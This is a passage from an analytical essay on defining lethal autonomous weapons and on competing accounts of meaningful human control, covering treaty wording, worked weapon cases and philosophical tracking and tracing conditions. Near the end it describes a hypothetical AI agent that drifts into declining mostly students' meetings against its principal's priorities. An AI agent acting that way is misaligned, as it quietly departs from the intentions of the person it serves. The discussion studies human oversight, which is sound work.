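"Results in loss of life" is a compromise in a decade-long dispute over the word "lethal". Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, a report for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States among the states that insisted on keeping the word. Brazil, Mexico, Norway and others considered it unnecessary, since the law of war doesn't classify weapons by whether they kill. When In den Bosch suggested "with lethal force" in August, Panama's delegate asked whether that would exclude a weapon that caused a civilian to lose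 a limb. Russia preferred "lethal consequences". In den Bosch objected that nobody knows the consequences until after the weapon has been used, though the adopted phrase also refers to a result.

Before the text was adopted without a vote, In den Bosch stated for the record that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting. The weapon must therefore be able to kill, but a particular strike need not kill anyone. A system that could only blind another drone's camera would not be covered. The radar-hunting munition is covered even if it hits an unstaffed radar, because its explosion could kill a crew.

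The last phrase, "without intervention by a human being operating the system", is less precise than the December draft, which specified intervention "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging. Under that draft, an operator who only steered the munition to its search area clearly had not intervened. That is still the natural reading of paragraph 25, but a government that wanted to exclude one of its weapons now has slightly more room to argue otherwise. The new wording also leaves unclear who counts as "operating the system", for example when an officer at a distant headquarters approves a target and a technician runs the weapon.

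### Who identifies the target?

In 2019 the GGE described autonomy in the identification, selection "or" engagement of a target, which suggests that performing one function is enough for a weapon to count as autonomous. With "and", a weapon must perform all three, so fewer weapons count. In 2025 some delegations cited the 2019 text as authority for "and", although, as Sari notes, it uses "or". The drafters also argued for years about whether to include "identify". The May 2025 draft dropped the word on the grounds that selecting a target includes identifying it. The December draft restored it because some states regarded identification and selection as separate phases.

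The word "identify" matters because people use it for different activities. Varella reports that some delegations took identifying a target to mean recognising an object that matches a target profile, while others took it to mean creating the profile. On the second reading, the radar-hunting munition would not identify anything, because engineers wrote its profile. With "and" in the sentence, neither it nor most of the other weapons under discussion would then count as autonomous. The ICRC warned of this and proposed defining identification as scanning the surroundings and matching a person or object to a predetermined profile. Sari counts five meanings in all, from detecting an object to judging that it is a lawful target.

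The drafters added a sentence to the December draft instead of including the ICRC's definition. Under that sentence, a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Without it, a government could argue that people had already "intervened" by setting those parameters. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the sentence did not reassure every observer.

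Other delegations feared that the sentence would cover ordinary homing missiles, so in March 2026 the drafters excluded cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target. This exclusion closely resembles the American category of semi-autonomous weapons. A HARM missile fired at a radar that the crew has located would be excluded. Sari argues that if the crew widens the settings so that the missile can attack any radar of a certain type in an area, it begins to resemble the autonomous case.

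The hardest wording to settle was "specific group of targets". Bangladesh wanted "group of specific targets", so that people would have to choose every member. In den Bosch kept the original wording and recorded that it means a grouping that personnel have determined, such as a particular formation. It doesn't cover a class of targets within which the machine picks what to attack. A tank company that scouts have found at a crossroads is therefore a specific group, but "all tanks of this model" is not.

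Ireland objected that the longer a weapon operates, the less reliable the operator's assessment of the target becomes. In den Bosch proposed requiring people to determine "the moment of engagement" as well. Singapore replied that nobody can determine exactly when a missile or torpedo will hit a moving target, and Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead.

The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with "capable of". A munition sent to attack one located radar could still choose among many on another day. The exclusion therefore has little effect if capability decides whether a weapon is autonomous. If the exclusion decides instead, the same munition can count as autonomous on one mission and not on the next, which makes the category hard to use in rules on design and testing, because those apply before any mission. Sari proposes focusing on how the operator and the system divide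 the work, because people do part of the identification and selection even when a weapon is autonomous. This seems better than arguing further over verbs, though states would have to describe that division for each type of use.

### Four weapons under five definitions

The table applies the definitions to the radar-hunting munition and three other cases. The close-in gun is modelled on the Phalanx, which has been in service since 1980 and can search, track, fire and check for a hit without input from the crew. In the last case, the weapon cannot strike until an operator approves, but the operator approves every request within a few seconds.

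| Definition | Landmine | Close-in gun | Radar-hunting munition | Rapid approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Outside its scope | Yes | Yes | No |
| ICRC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| British doctrine, 2017 | No | No | No | No |
| China, 2018 | No | No | No | No |
| Paragraph 25 | Disputed | Probably | Yes | No, unless it can also strike without approval |

The GGE's draft of July 2024 expressly excluded mines, although Article 36 observed that they met the draft's general description of an autonomous weapon. Sari would leave them out because a mine reacts to whatever sets it off and doesn't choose between candidates. This is true of the simplest mines, but some sea mines compare the magnetic field and sound of a passing ship with stored values, much as the munition compares radar pulses. A definition that excludes these mines but includes the munition again draws the line by how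 sophisticated the device is, as the distinction between "automatic" and "autonomous" did. A more practical reason for leaving mines out is that other treaties already regulate them.

Under paragraph 25, the ship's gun counts as lethal because it can shoot at crewed aircraft, even though incoming missiles have no crew. Czechia warned the GGE against a definition that automatically covers air defences with only seconds to respond. Several delegations have answered such worries by pointing out that falling within the definition doesn't by itself ban a weapon.

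Rapid approval is the most troubling case because it falls outside every definition in the table. The July 2024 draft would have covered it with a clause that extended the description to weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation" and so operate without appropriate human involvement and judgement. Article 36 welcomed the clause as protection against bad-faith interpretations. Without it, a manufacturer could add an approval button, give the operator two seconds to press it, and sell the weapon as human-controlled.

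The clause had a serious drawback, though, because whether input is "nominal" depends on the operator's time, information and workload. The same weapon might be autonomous on a busy night and not on a quiet one. To classify it, states would first have to agree how much human involvement is enough, which is the question the rest of the text is meant to answer. The December 2025 draft omits the clause, but this leaves a gap, because the draft requires human judgement and control only for lethal autonomous weapons, and the rapid-approval system isn't one. France correctly reminded the GGE that weapons outside the definition still fall under the existing law of war, but this doesn't help an operator who has two seconds to decide.

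### Would it be better to define the control?

Some participants would focus less on defining autonomy and more on specifying what control people must have. Article 36 accepts a working definition of autonomous weapons, but also holds that no weapon or practice in the use of force should be permitted without meaningful human control. Such a rule would apply to the rapid-approval system without anyone having to decide whether the machine "identifies" its targets. It would also be harder to evade by moving software between vehicles.

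Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that a single control rule for every autonomous weapon would be a mistake, because some defensive systems and weapons used in very limited settings may need less control than weapons that search for targets among civilians. If they are right, drafters of control rules have to sort weapons and uses into groups, and one obvious basis for sorting them is what a machine does without people. For example, limits on search time or the number of attacks make sense for a munition that finds its own targets, but make little sense for a rifle.

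Control is no easier to agree on than autonomy. When the GGE was about to adopt its report, Turkey stated for the United Nations record that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and should not imply constant direct control. If a requirement of control replaced the definition of autonomy, states would disagree about the meaning of control instead, and that disagreement would have larger consequences.

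A broad, rough definition based on targeting would be more workable, combined with a duty of adequate human control that also covers weapons needing a person's approval. Borderline cases such as the ship's gun would then matter less, because a weapon that met the definition would face requirements suited to its use instead of a ban. The rapid-approval system would no longer escape scrutiny because someone had pressed a button, but states would have to specify what that person must know and be able to do.

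## What makes human control meaningful?

On most accounts, human control over an attack is meaningful when the people who start it know enough to predict what the weapon will hit, and they will be held accountable for the result. The accounts differ on whether someone must also be able to stop the weapon after launch, and on how much a person may leave to software or colleagues.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a dispute about British policy. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, assured the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. But his ministry's doctrine had called it "only a small technical step" to let an uncrewed aircraft fire based on its sensors alone, and had considered this legal if the control system assessed the rules of war properly. The following month, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) asked Britain to spell out the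 promise and commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so a promise that required only this would rule out nothing.

It listed three requirements. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, the mission's aim, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and the reason for suggesting any specific object as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its consequences.

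### Two premises and the gap between them

Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for CCW delegates, supported the idea of meaningful human control with two extreme cases. In one, a weapon roams at will and kills people without reporting to anyone, which no state was likely to defend. In the other, a person presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. The political scientist Heather Roff and Article 36's managing partner, Richard Moyes, later restated these cases as premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They wrote that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that pressing a button on a computer's cue, without understanding, is not control in any substantive sense.

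Hardly anyone rejects either premise, which helps to explain why the phrase spread, but together they exclude only the extremes. The radar-hunting munition falls between those extremes. Its commander chose a desert, a period and a target profile, which is far more control than letting a weapon roam, but knows less than a sniper would about what the weapon will hit.

It is also unclear whether "the attack" is the launch, which the commander started by a positive action, or the dive, which no person started. Article 36 accepts that one attack can include several target objects, but thinks control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need fresh thought about the target and its surroundings. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that other people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so they might mean control over weapon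 systems, over the critical functions or over attacks. These are very different, because an air force that carefully tests and programs the munition has good control over it as a system but may have little control over a particular dive.

Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, objects to each of Article 36's requirements, arguing that the law of war already obliges attackers to gather information, that requiring a positive human action sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy attractive, and that accountability comes after the attack and so can't affect how the weapon behaves. The objection about speed holds only if "the attack" means the munition's dive, because launching it by hand doesn't slow it down later. On accountability, Roff and Moyes argue convincingly that people who expect to face consequences design, buy and use weapons differently. The information requirement does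 overlap with existing law, but a rule can still be useful if it specifies what commanders must know to comply.

### Knowing enough to launch

One way to find the threshold is to look at weapons that people already accept. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, reviewed how soldiers, pilots and ships' crews use force today. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, has perhaps a few seconds to decide, and then leaves the missile to guide itself. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can fire at incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot. Horowitz and Scharre consider the people in such cases to be in control, and they extract three components from them:

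- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

The person with the light bulb fails the test because they have no information to base a decision on. The commander of the radar-hunting munition can pass even without a radio link, because Horowitz and Scharre accept weapons that nobody can recall, as long as trained operators understand how the weapons behave and where they fail. On the narrow mission of 25 square kilometres and half an hour, a commander who had looked for airports and other protected emitters would probably pass. On the wide mission, where the chance of a wrong acceptance was about 30%, it is hard to see how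 a commander could know enough.

Horowitz and Scharre argue that states won't adopt a definition that outlaws weapons they use without controversy. They are probably right about what governments will accept, but current practice could still be too lax. In a statement to the Geneva meeting that April, their think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015), presented the components as a description of how people control weapons that are not autonomous. It left open whether the concept was useful and whether the CCW should adopt it.

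Roff and Moyes derive four elements of meaningful human control from the control of technology in general. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the result they want, how the technology works and the setting. A person must act while that information is still current, and some timely intervention must be possible afterwards. Finally, people must be accountable to a known standard. These elements apply before a war, when engineers design the weapon and armed forces buy it and train with it, and during and after an attack.

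Roff and Moyes's most useful point is that predictability depends on where and for how long a weapon is used, as well as on the weapon itself. The outcome becomes harder for a commander to foresee as the surroundings become more complex, the area wider and the search longer, as on the wide mission. They also worry that autonomy will stretch the legal idea of an attack. If a nine-hour search over 400 square kilometres counts as a single attack, one judgement at launch has to cover everything that drives, walks or transmits there during those nine hours. They therefore require control at the tactical level, where someone must apply the law to a particular attack, and would not accept a general's approval of the campaign as a substitute.

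The element of timely intervention does not require a human to intervene, because Roff and Moyes allow "another system, process, or human" to do so, in some cases within picoseconds. An automatic circuit that aborts a weapon's dive when it detects an airport's radar would be a sensible safeguard. But it gives nobody a chance to reconsider the strike, so it is human control only in the sense that somebody designed it.

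### Limiting the weapon and its surroundings

If people's ability to predict what a weapon will do depends on the setting, they can gain control by changing the setting. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, recommends combining three types of measure to compensate for the user not knowing exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where. The first type limits the weapon's targets, task, effects, and area and time of operation, and requires a way to deactivate it. The second restricts the environment, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out while it operates. The third lets people supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

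In the narrow mission, the target profile, small area, half-hour limit and self-destruct mechanism restrict the weapon, and the choice of an empty desert restricts the environment. Nobody supervises the weapon after launch, so whether human control is meaningful depends on whether intervention is "necessary" on this mission. By Boulanin and colleagues' legal standard, the user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and able to limit them as the law requires. If a patrol has confirmed that the area is empty and no road crosses it, half an hour without a link may well meet that standard. If a road runs through the area, it probably would not, and the air force would need to close the road or fit a link.

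Letting one kind of measure make up for another is sensible, because an air force can't close a road behind enemy lines but may be able to keep a radio link open. But the framework doesn't specify how much of each is enough. Boulanin and colleagues also think that ethics may require stricter limits than the law, particularly for weapons that target people, so a combination that is adequate for attacking a radar could be too weak for attacking its crew on foot.

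### Supervising closely enough

Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts that campaigns on these weapons, starts from psychology instead. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) contrasts the fast, automatic thinking that people use to ride a bicycle with the slow deliberation they need for difficult choices. People who are thinking fast suppress doubt, favour whatever is suggested and ignore missing evidence. They may take a man firing a rifle for a fighter, when a second look might reveal that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats.

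Sharkey adapts the older scales of automation into five levels and judges each by whether it allows deliberation. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) uses nearly the same levels but lets the required level vary with the mission.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target and starts the attack | Ideal | Normal rule |
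| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable with real deliberation | Normal rule |
| 3 | Software picks a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Only as an agreed exception |
| 4 | Software picks a target and a person can veto | Unacceptable | Only as an agreed exception, for defence against objects |
| 5 | Software picks a target and attacks | Unacceptable | Ruled out, unless area and time are extremely tight |

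Sharkey rejects level 3, where the operator approves a target the computer has selected, because experiments suggest that operators tend to accept what a computer proposes. Sharkey also rejects level 4, where the operator can only veto the attack, because a short veto period makes this worse. By this standard, the radar-hunting munition fails whether it has no link to an operator, a veto or an approval button, however small its search area. The distinction between level 3 and level 2, where the operator chooses from a list of targets, seems weak, though. If only one radar is transmitting, the list has one entry, and choosing that target is the same as approving it. Sharkey's main concern is whether operators have enough time, attention and information, which an air force could provide or withhold at either level.

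Sharkey also sets five conditions for meaningful control. The commander or operator must be fully aware of the target area when starting a specific attack, be able to notice and react to changes, stay mentally engaged in the attack, have time to deliberate, and have a way to suspend or abort it quickly. Horowitz and Scharre had already criticized a similar list from ICRAC. They pointed out that people have fought without a perfect view of the target since at least the catapult, and that even a weapon as old as the thrown rock can't be called back once released.

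This objection works against the literal wording but less well against the reason for it. A rock lands within seconds, so what the thrower saw is still accurate when it hits, but a munition that searches for hours may strike after the situation has changed. A rule could therefore require a link only when the flight is long enough, or the area busy enough, for the facts to change.

Amoroso and Tamburrini build this kind of variation into their rules. Every arrangement must keep people in place to act as a "fail-safe" when the weapon goes wrong, to be in a position to bear criminal responsibility, and to ensure that a moral agent takes decisions about people's lives. "If-then" rules then match the level of control to the weapon's task, surroundings and way of working. For instance, an operator with a veto is enough if the weapon only defends against objects such as incoming shells and works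 in a sufficiently structured setting. Levels 1 and 2 apply to everything else, unless states agree on an exception.

These rules are strict on loitering munitions. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss Harpy, whose newer version can search for nine hours, long enough for an enemy to move a radar next to a school or hospital. A human veto would not be enough for Harpy, because it is an offensive weapon. They would allow approval at level 3 for some weapons that attack people or crewed equipment in places like deserts, but they treat loitering as a reason to require more human control.

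The narrow mission resembles Amoroso and Tamburrini's borderline case, the British Brimstone missile in the mode where it searches a "kill box" that an operator has marked out. The operator must believe the box contains valid targets, but the missile picks one of them, and Amoroso and Tamburrini see a missing link between the human decision and the strike. By contrast, they count a salvo fired at one particular line of tanks as fully human targeting, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They report that the Royal Air Force had Brimstone modified for Afghanistan because the autonomous mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement there.

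### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies the six accounts to three missions. Only Amoroso and Tamburrini's account, which discusses Harpy, considers a case like this in detail, so the entries are inferences. They assume that the narrow area contains no known protected emitter and that an operator who must approve the strike has time and useful information.

| Account | Wide mission, no link | Narrow mission, no link | Narrow mission, approval required |
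|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Roff and Moyes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Boulanin and colleagues | No | Probably | Yes |
| Sharkey | No | No | No |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No | Probably not | Perhaps, if states agree |

Nobody is likely to defend the wide mission, so the disagreement is over whether good knowledge before launch can replace a person's involvement afterwards. It seems reasonable to think it can for half an hour in an empty desert. An approval button may add less control than the table suggests, because it helps only if the operator has information that the receiver lacks. If the screen shows only "match found", the operator can't tell a right match from a wrong one and will approve both. A commander with a good map and no button could have more control than that operator.

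### The pilot above the clouds

Some of these tests may be too strict even for ordinary weapons. Merel Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post based on research with more than 50 practitioners, describes an F-16 pilot bombing a military compound at night, through thick cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of harm to civilians, the recommended weapons, the aim point and the weather forecast. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to the release area, the computer suggests the best moment to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. The bomb then steers itself to the target using satellite guidance.

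The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and makes no legal assessment. The pilot would fail several of Sharkey's conditions, including full awareness of the target area, and uncomfortably resembles the person with the light bulb. Ekelhof concludes that control in a modern air force is distributed. Different people set objectives, approve targets, estimate harm to civilians and choose weapons, often before anyone knows which aircraft will fly. It is therefore more useful to ask how the whole organisation controls its important targeting decisions than to ask whether the last person to touch the weapon controls them.

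Ekelhof is right about the pilot, and several practical accounts can allow for this. Article 36 required information from planners as well as operators. Horowitz and Scharre let people rely on colleagues' decisions, though not blindly, and hold each person responsible for their own part. In a later piece for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff denies that meaningful control ever meant physical control of a weapon, and includes in it the wider structures people create to manage war.

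But the F-16 case offers only limited support for autonomous weapons, because one person chose that compound, however many others shared the work. If the radar-hunting munition dives on a radar in the south of its area, nobody at any stage chose that radar. Adding planners, lawyers and commanders doesn't change that unless they limit the area so tightly that they have in effect chosen the target. The Dutch government has argued that commanders can exercise meaningful control while planning an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this for targets that planners know about in advance, but not for a weapon that searches for targets after people have stopped making decisions.

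Distributing control among several people creates a risk even without autonomy. Suppose the lawyers approve the compound at noon and a family takes shelter there at nine that evening. The people who judged the target have gone home, and the pilot can't see through the cloud. Everyone may have done their job properly, yet nobody could have noticed the change. An organisation that relies on distributed control needs somebody whose job is to check that the earlier decisions still hold.

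*Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog, extends distributed control to the programmers. It argues that because people write a weapon's software, the software is itself a means of human control. The choice is then between a decision that someone makes live and a procedure that someone wrote earlier. This is a useful response to talk of machines "taking over". The post also requires whatever measures will keep the operation within the commander's intent and the law, whether or not a person stays in the loop. Without that requirement, a landmine would be under human control because an engineer designed its fuse, and the word "meaningful" would exclude almost nothing. Philosophers have proposed more exact conditions, called tracking and tracing, for control without directly steering the system.

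### Judgement without control, and control without judgement

The F-16 case also shows that different people can hold judgement and control. The lawyer who reviewed the compound exercised judgement about the target but couldn't stop the bomb. The pilot could have refused to release it, which is a real form of control, but had little basis for judging whether the strike was lawful. This division works as long as what the lawyer knew at noon is still true when the pilot releases the bomb.

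The American directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control". Boulanin and colleagues treat such wordings as expressing much the same concern, but they can lead to different results in practice. A commander who decides that every radar of a certain family in the desert is worth destroying, launches the munition and doesn't monitor it afterwards has exercised judgement over the use of force, though only about a class of objects. A requirement for control would at least raise the question of what happens between launch and strike.

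Control without judgement is easier to mistake for safety, because people can see that the operator has a button to press. Trabucco gives the example of a screen that shows a 95% probability that a target is an enemy. If the screen emphasised the 5% chance that it isn't, the same operator might respond differently. The operator has the same control either way, but the quality of their judgement depends on how a designer laid out the screen.

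Most practical accounts require both judgement and control, but don't always distinguish them. Requirements for information, time and understanding protect judgement, while those for positive action, limits and an abort link protect control. The distinction helps when a requirement isn't met, because the remedies differ. For example, a better map won't restore control to a commander who has lost the abort link. An operator who can't tell an airport from an air-defence site has a problem of judgement, which a second abort button won't fix.

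### Is "meaningful" too vague?

Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, complains that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice. Horowitz and Scharre feared that the phrase would become an "empty platitude" that seems to settle the problem while everyone means something different by it. They had some reason to worry. Human Rights Watch (2016) described fully autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and ICRAC (2018) told the GGE that a weapon under such control would no longer be autonomous, so for both groups, requiring control amounts to banning the weapons. Boulanin and colleagues, however, use the idea of human control to set out how armed forces might use autonomous weapons acceptably. A government could endorse the phrase without revealing whether it meant a ban or conditions for acceptable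 use.

Defenders of the phrase "meaningful human control" see its vagueness as an advantage, at least at first. Roff and Moyes regard "meaningful" mainly as a sign that governments still have to work out what kind of control is necessary, and they expect the answer to be partly political. Amoroso and Tamburrini say the phrase's "constructive ambiguity" let states with different positions talk to each other, and that the phrase moved the debate away from definitions of autonomy. The law of war also uses open terms. Lawyers apply the proportionality rule even though nobody can state exactly when civilian harm becomes "excessive".

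That comparison supports the defenders only up to a point. The proportionality rule is vague about how much harm is too much, but it specifies the two things a commander must weigh, expected civilian harm and military advantage. The phrase "meaningful human control" by itself doesn't specify what must be controlled or why. This is more harmful than vagueness about how much control is needed, which may be unavoidable because a desert and a city need different limits. It lets one army count a commander's approval of a nine-hour search as meaningful control while another insists on a decision about each strike.

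The practical accounts already contain much of what a clearer rule would need. Almost all of them mention area and time, and Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes a test based on time, geography and "discernment". A reasonable minimum would require the person who launches an attack to know what in the search area could match the target profile, and to have good grounds for expecting this to stay true until the weapon strikes or shuts itself down. If they can't meet this standard, they should shorten the search, shrink the area or keep a link that lets an informed person stop the attack. Drafters would still have to argue about how much certainty is enough, but a commander could at least check the area, the time and the state of the link before launch.

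## Can a machine be under human control when nobody is steering it?

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a machine can be under human control without anyone steering it. They set two conditions, tracking and tracing, neither of which mentions an abort button or a radio link. Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of people and to the relevant facts. Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

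### Guidance control

The account comes from a theory of when people are responsible for their acts. Many philosophers have thought that someone is responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza rejected this in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. A thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt explains why. Suppose a soldier decides to shoot a prisoner, unaware of a device in their brain that would have forced the same decision if they had begun to waver. The soldier doesn't waver, so the device does nothing. The soldier could not have avoided shooting, yet most people would still hold them responsible, because the decision came from their own thinking.

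Fischer and Ravizza say that the soldier had "guidance control". It depends on the mechanism behind the act, meaning the process that led to the decision, and it has two conditions:

- The mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. In many situations it would recognise strong reasons for or against the act, and in at least some of them the person would act on those reasons.
- The mechanism is the agent's own. The person has taken responsibility for it, which involves seeing that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for this.

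Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may know that they ought to go out and rescue a neighbour, but stay inside however strong the reason is, because the process behind their decisions isn't responsive enough to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons quite well, but the process isn't their own. By contrast, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of how they decide, and can't blame the coin afterwards.

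A coin is outside the person's head, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven go much further by treating an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act. Fischer and Ravizza's theory allows this because it doesn't base responsibility on a special power that only humans have. If responsibility required such a power, handing any decision to a machine would end responsibility for it. On their theory, one can ask whether the whole process, including the machine, responds to reasons and belongs to somebody.

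### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, however much software lies between people and the effects. They borrow their test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. For a system that checks whether children are near a target, this gives two requirements:

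- If children were present, the system would report them.
- If no children were present, the system would not report any.

Similarly, if the people behind the weapon had different moral reasons, for instance because the supposed children turned out to be armed men, the weapon's behaviour would have to change to match.

A good record isn't enough to establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the background of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The radar-hunting munition could likewise have a perfect record in the desert because it responds to some feature that only happens to accompany enemy radars there.

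Whether a system tracks the facts can also depend on who uses it. A fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high is good enough for a crew that knows about the error but misleads a new crew.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can meet the condition even if it works by probabilities, and they expect people to set a threshold of reliability for each purpose. The machine doesn't have to understand morality, because the "system" includes the people, rules and surroundings as well as the device. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control on a road with separate cycle lanes. Similarly, limiting the munition's mission to 25 square kilometres and half an hour keeps it away from most of the facts it can't respond to, so the system as a whole tracks better even though the munition hasn't changed.

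Wood (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about weapons that select and attack targets without live human oversight, arguing that limits people set beforehand on the operation and its targets can keep both control and responsibility clear. Others who draw on the Delft account require more. Liu and Xu, for example, also require an effective way to intervene when a system drifts from its goals, which the munition without a radio link doesn't have.

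### Tracing

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be too drunk at that moment to control the car. They are still responsible, because they chose to drink when they knew they would be driving. Philosophers say that the responsibility "traces back" to the earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person's earlier choices to a chain of people and machines. At least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must meet both of these requirements:

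- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects because of their role.

The condition applies before anything goes wrong. Airliners have collision-avoidance systems that can swerve automatically when another aircraft comes too close. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that a pilot should check in advance, or have someone check, that such a system will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. A pilot who skips this check and later can't avoid a collision is responsible for having skipped it. Designers should make checking reasonably easy.

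This demand is hard to meet for weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone. The list includes the drone's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in the place where it is used, the chance that an enemy will take over its software, and whether staff can switch it off at once. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all this merely because official procedures tell them to.

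### Meeting one condition but not the other

Suppose a commander has studied the munition's trial reports, knows that it has no sensor for people, accepts responsibility for whatever it hits, and launches it. An hour later, a group of refugees stops beside an enemy radar. The commander has a strong reason not to strike, but the munition would dive whether or not the refugees were there. The system meets the tracing condition because one person, the commander, understands the weapon and their own responsibility for what it hits. However, it fails the tracking condition because it cannot respond to the refugees' presence or to the commander's reason not to strike.

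Suppose a later model recognises people and doesn't attack when they are near. It follows the commander's list of protected sites, including any changes the commander makes. It tracks well on its present missions. Its engineers know that it can't recognise people under canvas, but they consider its use the air force's business. The commander accepts responsibility for each launch but has had only an hour's training and believes that the munition recognises people everywhere. The system fails tracing because no one both knows the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

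A weapon can be out of human control even when it does everything right. In this story, for example, nobody would notice the danger if the air force moved the munition from the desert to a region full of tents.

### Near and distant reasons

The original account doesn't specify which reasons a system should track. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) rank these reasons by how close they are to the machine's behaviour. More distant reasons usually come earlier in time and are more general, and they include simpler ones, as a plan to drive home includes many intentions to turn or brake. The table applies their scale to a partly automated car and the radar-hunting munition.

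| Reason | Typical holder | Car | Munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention of the moment | Driver or operator | Brake now | Abort this dive |
| Plan | Driver or commander | Get home safely | Open a route through the air defences |
| Law | Government | Stop and help after an accident | Attack only military objectives |
| Values | Society | Protect life on the road | Spare people who take no part in the war |

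Delay doesn't make a person's intention a more distant reason for what a machine does, because only the order of the reasons matters. If somebody on Earth tells a rover on Mars to steer away from a crater, the signal may take about 14 minutes to arrive, but that person's intention is still the nearest reason for what the rover does.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to analyse a 2016 crash in which a Tesla Model S on "Autopilot" failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and hit it, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot required drivers to stay ready to take over, and Tesla argued that the driver had not monitored the car properly despite several warnings. The car responded to the nearest reasons, since it would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. But it did not respond to the driver's intention to arrive safely. It did not detect the lorry or recognise that the driver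 was in no position to step in, so it didn't slow down and stop at the roadside. Better automation could therefore have given the driver more control.

This is persuasive, but every driver intends to arrive safely, so almost any crash would show that a car had failed to track a reason. Without the threshold of reliability, saying that a car was not under meaningful human control would mean little more than that something had gone wrong.

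Distant reasons matter even more for AI agents that take many small steps. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. It has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already taken. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The research leader considers supervising students a central duty and would object to this pattern, but no single refusal reveals it.

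Having the research leader approve every message would defeat the purpose of using the agent. Baum and colleagues propose that the leader instead write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, covering its purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back. Afterwards, the leader inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. A commander who sets a search area and a target profile does something similar. But the research leader can still apologise to the students if the agent makes a mistake, while a review after a strike can only improve the next mission.

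### When people's reasons conflict

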